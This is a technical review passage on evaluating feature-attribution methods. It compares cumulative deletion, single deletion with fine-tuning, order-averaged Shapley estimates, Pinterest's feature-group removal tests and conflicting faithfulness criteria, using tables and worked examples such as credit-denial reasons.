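Results from testing the order on another network are harder to interpret. On correctly classified images, MDA's score on one transformer fell by 24% when the order came from a related transformer, and the learned ranking's score fell by about 9%. An order that exploits one network's weak spots should transfer badly, but so should one that correctly explains behaviour unique to that network. A map that only marks the object would transfer well without explaining either network.

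Retraining would remove the advantage an order gains only because its masked inputs are unfamiliar to the model, but Wang and Wang did not try it. Class information leakage could also be worse for an optimised order, because the search chooses each mask to suppress or preserve a particular class.

To check whether their orders depended on lucky combinations of words, Zhou and Shah added random noise to the ranks, with a standard deviation of up to four places. The optimised orders lost slightly more than the others on some measures but still had the best AOPC.

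The most direct check uses a model known to rely on particular words. Zhou and Shah gave film reviews random labels and inserted words or sentences that matched the labels, so that a new model had to rely on the insertions. If they had inserted k words, they measured what share of the k top-ranked words were insertions. For single inserted words, beam search, LIME and single deletion all scored 1.00. When only one class received a sentence, beam search scored highest at 0.92, compared with 0.84 for LIME. When both classes received a sentence, beam search scored 0.67, below LIME and single deletion (both 0.72) and the gradient map (0.70), which had the worst score of any attribution in the main test.

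Zhou and Shah attribute the difference to the fact that, when only one class has an inserted sentence, removing it produces an ordinary example of the other class. When both classes have one, removing it produces a review that belongs to neither, so ranking the whole sentence first no longer has a clear advantage in the search.

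## Removing one feature at a time and averaging over orders

In a cumulative test, every replacement stays in place, so a search for the best deletion order can exploit the accumulated damage. Single deletion prevents this by restoring each feature before replacing the next. If an image has 16 patches, every altered copy keeps 15 of them, whereas a cumulative test has replaced half the image after eight steps. For a fixed model, input and replacement value, deleting each feature gives exactly one drop in the model's output, and measuring the drops for all d features takes d + 1 runs of the model.

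However, each drop measures a feature's effect only when all the others are present. In the lender's model ab + 0.6c, the Shapley values have a rank correlation of −1 with the single-deletion drops, the worst possible score. In the redundant version, max(a, b) + 0.6c, the same Shapley values have a rank correlation of 1, even though the drops miss the one point that a and b together add to the output.

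### Fine-tuning on images with one missing patch

Even one replaced patch may be unfamiliar to a model. Hesse and colleagues deal with this in their in-domain single-deletion score:

1. Fine-tune a trained network for 30 passes through the ImageNet training set. In half of the images, replace one randomly chosen patch out of 16 with zeros, which correspond to the mean colour.
2. Take each validation image, blank each of its patches in turn, and record how far the raw score of the target class falls.
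3. Add up the attribution scores within each patch.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums, and average it over all images.

The even split in the first step matches the test, which always compares an intact image with one missing a patch. Because the fine-tuning does not depend on any attribution, a single network is enough to compare all the methods.

The masks also cannot cause class information leakage. Let C be the class and M the mask. The mask's information about the class is I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C), where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With 16 equally likely patches, H(M) is 4 bits. The choice of patch does not depend on the image or its label, so H(M | C) is also 4 bits and I(C; M) is zero. Leakage requires I(C; M) to exceed the mitigator, which is never negative, so there is none. The proof would not hold for patches that follow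 the contours of objects, because their shapes could depend on the class.

### How much harm one patch can do

Hesse and colleagues checked the fine-tuning by measuring accuracy on intact images and on images missing the one patch whose deletion most harms classification. In effect, the second measurement counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly whichever of the 16 patches is deleted.

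| Network | Intact, before fine-tuning | Intact, after | Worst patch missing, before | Worst patch missing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.76% | 70.55% | 30.84% | 43.42% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.12% | 76.92% | 41.94% | 53.97% |
| VGG-16 | 71.59% | 72.07% | 36.39% | 46.31% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 81.43% | 82.74% | 57.92% | 64.55% |

Before fine-tuning, replacing the most harmful of the 16 patches in each image lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 34.2 points. After fine-tuning, the drop was 23.0 points, about a third smaller, although the replacements hid just as much of each image. Even a single replacement can therefore cause an artefact. A typical patch lowers accuracy much less than the worst one.

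The fine-tuned network may also have learned to use evidence that the original ignored, in which case part of the original loss was real. Hesse and colleagues compared the two versions to rule out a large change. The versions' probabilities for the target class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an ordinary VGG-16. Their Grad-CAM maps were also much more alike than those of the ResNet and the VGG. This is a lenient standard, because networks with different designs should differ more than two versions of one network. Comparing the fine-tuned network with one fine-tuned for just as long on intact images would have isolated the effect of the missing patches.

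### Twenty-three attribution methods

Hesse and colleagues tested 23 methods: 19 on the ResNet-50, two designed for vision transformers, and two networks built to provide their own explanations. They also ran single deletion without fine-tuning and an ordinary cumulative test. Higher scores are better in every column, but the cumulative scores are on a different scale from the two correlations.

| Method on ResNet-50 | Cumulative deletion | Single deletion, original network | Single deletion, fine-tuned network |
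|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.264 | 0.174 | 0.111 |
| Integrated Gradients, random reference | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Gradient map | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |

Grad-CAM ranked first in both tests on the original network, but Integrated Gradients with a random reference input did slightly better after fine-tuning. The single-deletion rankings before and after fine-tuning were otherwise similar, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Switching from cumulative to single deletion made a larger difference to Integrated Gradients, which had done much worse than RISE under cumulative deletion.

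Absolute values always did better than signed scores in the cumulative test. With the in-domain score, taking absolute values halved the result for the better versions of Integrated Gradients but slightly improved three weaker methods. Hesse and colleagues then repeated the cumulative test, recomputing the attribution after every removal, and the signed versions of Integrated Gradients and of gradient × input ranked highest. This may be because the sign matters most for small changes to the image that the attribution explains, while a fixed attribution is used to predict the effects of changes to a very different image.

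The choice of replacement values hardly affected the in-domain ranking. The ranking with zeros had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the ranking with random values and 0.96 with the ranking with a blur. Each replacement had its own fine-tuned network, so the stability could come from the fine-tuning or from removing only one patch. The number of patches also had little effect on the order of the methods, but with 64 patches most scores lay between 0 and 0.06, too close together to be useful.

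BagNet-33, which classifies an image by averaging evidence from small regions, had by far the highest score, 0.797. This design makes the effects of distant patches nearly additive, so deleting one patch at a time misses little of their joint effect. Deeper ResNets scored lower, and across all networks, more accurate ones tended to have lower scores. Hesse and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are harder to attribute correctly. Stronger interactions between patches could also lower the score, even for an attribution that divides joint effects correctly.

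Another limit is that the score shows only how closely other methods approximate occlusion. An attribution made by blanking the same patches in the fine-tuned network's input would score exactly 1, because it would consist of the measured drops. The test is useful if the user wants to know the single-patch effects. Hesse and colleagues defend measuring these effects as one of several possible simplifications of a model too complex to describe exactly.

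### Half the credit for two copies

When a model has two copies of the same information, it is possible to measure how much single deletion misses. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, trained a forecasting network on eight input series. Two were equally noisy copies of the signal that drove the target, and the other six were noise. The pair's joint value is the increase in squared error when both copies are missing. They compared it with the credit the pair received from single deletion, which they call leave-one-out, and from averaging over orders of removal. The numbers are means over ten runs.

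| Correlation between the copies | Share credited by leave-one-out | Share credited by averaging over orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | 104% |
| 0.80 | 42% | 109% |
| 0.20 | 84% | 72% |

The standard deviations in the last row, 32 and 47 points, are too large to tell the methods apart. For the close copies, however, leave-one-out misses at least half of the pair's value.

The separate losses add up to half the joint loss because the error is squared. Suppose the target is s, both copies equal s, and the forecast is their average. Replacing one copy with zero gives a forecast of s/2 and a squared error of s²/4, so the two separate losses add up to s²/2. Replacing both gives a squared error of s². The forecast itself is additive, since each copy contributes s/2 regardless of the other. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a blind spot when importance means a change in error, but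 it does not show that either copy is sufficient for the network. If either were, as in max(a, b), leave-one-out would assign the pair no importance.

### Many random orders instead of one

Averaging over orders keeps the cumulative procedure but stops relying on any particular order:

1. Choose a random order of the features.
2. Remove them one after another and record the drop at each step.
3. Repeat with new random orders and average each feature's drops.

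The averages approach the Shapley values as the number of orders grows. The drops within each order add up to the total fall in output, so the averages do too, for any number of orders. The random error of each average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent orders. For 196 patches, 20 orders take 3,940 runs of the model.

Running each order in reverse as well often reduces the error. In the lender's model, removing a, b and c in that order produces drops of 1, 0 and 0.6. In the reverse order, the drops for a, b and c are 0, 1 and 0.6. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, which are the Shapley values. Averaging an order with its reverse gives the Shapley values for any model whose interactions involve only pairs, because each feature comes before its partner in one order and after it in the other. With a product of three features, the average is ½ for the first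 and last features removed and 0 for the middle one, but each has a Shapley value of ⅓, so more pairs of orders are needed.

Averaging over orders can also hide a feature's importance in the context that matters. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ influences the target directly. Suppose X₁ and the independent noise added at each link all have a variance of 1. If importance means explained variance, X₁ explains 1 unit when it comes first but nothing once X₂ or X₃ is known. It comes first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is ⅓, although someone who has the other two features can discard it without losing any explained variance. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats a feature's value on its own, its value after all the others and its Shapley value as separate quantities.

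Averaging also does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because about half of the drops in every order come from inputs that are mostly replaced. When Zhao and colleagues removed whole series instead of single time points and computed exact Shapley values, the two copies received 347% of their joint value. They suggest this was partly because removing the entire history of only one copy produced inputs far from the training data.

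The advantage of the averaged ranking also depended on the values that replaced the removed inputs. Zhao and colleagues compared it with leave-one-out in a cumulative deletion test on 27 trained forecasting models for weather, electrical equipment and exchange rates. The averaged ranking did better in 26 cases when the replacements were mean values, but in only 11 when they were predicted from the remaining inputs.

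*DECAF* (You, 2026) offers a way to separate some of these effects. The method gradually reveals two images that differ in one factor, such as the background, and records the difference between the model's outputs at each stage. If the outputs for the complete images are nearly equal, it counts any earlier difference as "fragility". If they are not, it counts differences in the same direction as the final one as evidence and differences in the opposite direction as contradiction. In a test of 72 image classifiers, changing only the way the images were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80%. Evidence hardly changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. Fragility could come from unfamiliar inputs, but the paper notes that uncertainty near a decision boundary can also produce it.

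### 189 groups of features at Pinterest

The largest comparison of the three approaches comes from a recommender system. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest decides which features to remove from its models. One of these models predicts, among other things, whether a user will tap on an image to see it close up. Pinterest tests a feature by shuffling the feature's values between examples and measuring the relative change in AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A positive change means that the model did better with the shuffled values, which makes the feature a candidate for removal.

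Arun and colleagues measured 189 groups of features in three ways on the same 1.5 million examples. Each group had passed this test alone.

| Estimate | Sum of the changes in AUC | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Each group shuffled alone | +6.554% | No group lowered AUC, because this was the condition for inclusion |
| Groups shuffled cumulatively in one fixed order | +3.084% | 68 of 176 non-zero changes were negative |
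| Average over 20 random orders | +3.079% | Of 176 groups with a positive change alone, 53 had one in every order |

Adding up the separate effects more than doubled the estimated benefit of removing the whole set. In the fixed order, the benefit peaked at 3.899% after 64 groups had been removed and then declined, so many later groups were useful to the model once the earlier ones were gone. In the random orders, the average change fell from 0.0327% for the first 38 positions to 0.0030% for the last 38. Arun and colleagues also ran every order in reverse, which put the same groups in early and late positions, so the decline cannot be due to weaker groups coming last.

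The averages were not stable enough to judge individual groups. The model uses some features in two places, and for one embedding (a list of numbers that represents an item), the average effect was +0.080% for one copy and −0.050% for the other. Only their combined effect has a clear meaning. By contrast, the estimated total for all 189 groups had a standard error of just 0.008 percentage points.

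Arun and colleagues therefore use individual tests to find candidate features for removal, but require a joint test before they retrain a model without those features. The joint test measures the change they intend to make, in a single pass instead of 20. Its result can still depend on the metric. Shuffling all 189 groups improved AUC for close-ups but lowered PR-AUC, which puts more weight on rare positive cases, by 3.769% for clicks on links. Features that pass the joint test can also fail later. In Pinterest's search model, a set of 59 features passed the offline checks, including retraining, but failed a live test with users. A smaller set of 48 passed, and the company removed those features.

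These estimates measure global importance, which is a feature's effect on performance over a whole data set. They do not explain why the model recommended a particular image to a particular user. A feature could raise some predictions and lower others without changing AUC, and still be decisive in an individual case. The size of the discrepancies at Pinterest is therefore weak evidence about attributions for single predictions, but the dependence on order has the same cause in both settings.

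### Different tests for different claims

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* sorts eight tests into three groups by what an explanation is taken to mean in each. Tests of correspondence check whether the scores predict how the output changes. DFKI places correlations based on single deletion in the same family as Sensitivity-n and similar tests on random sets. Tests of dependence, such as AOPC, check whether disturbing the top features changes the output. Tests of retained support, such as insertion, check whether the top features are enough to keep the output high, or whether disturbing the others leaves it unchanged.

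These claims can conflict even with the same model, input and replacement values. In an example with four features, the output is 20 when all are present, and removing each one alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

| Attribution scores | Mean squared error in predicting the single drops (lower is better) | Drop when only the top two features remain (lower is better) | Drop when the top two features are removed (higher is better) |
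|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one test. The first perfectly predicts the drop from removing each feature alone, but its top two features are nearly useless without the other two. None of the results is a measurement error, so averaging the three scores would not bring the tester closer to a correct ranking.

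Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *The Directed Prediction Change* that cumulative tests rated plain gradients only slightly better than random scores, even on linear models, where the gradient describes the effect of a small change exactly. If a feature has a positive gradient and the replacement is higher than its original value, the output rises, and the test counts this against the gradient. Their corrected score accounts for the direction of the replacement. It suits attributions that describe small changes, while the ordinary test suits those that compare the input with a reference. The correction helped more on credit records than on images of skin lesions.

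The choice of test therefore has to start from what someone wants to do with the explanation:

| What the user wants to know | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Which single feature would change this prediction most? | Single deletion |
| Can the model do without this whole set? | Joint removal of the set |
| How should the features share the total effect? | Comparison with averages over many orders |
| Is this short list enough to support the prediction? | Keeping only the listed features |

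Some uses combine several of these aims. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley value. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* considers an applicant with a short credit history and high use of existing credit, which together add 4 to the log-odds of default but add nothing separately. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4 points. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the applicant could not learn of the most important error from the notice.

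Single deletion would rank these two factors first. But if either factor alone were enough to trigger the 4-point penalty, correcting one would change nothing, and neither would appear in the notice. Testing the two factors together reveals the 4 points in both cases, though the applicant would still need the single-deletion results to know whether correcting one is enough.
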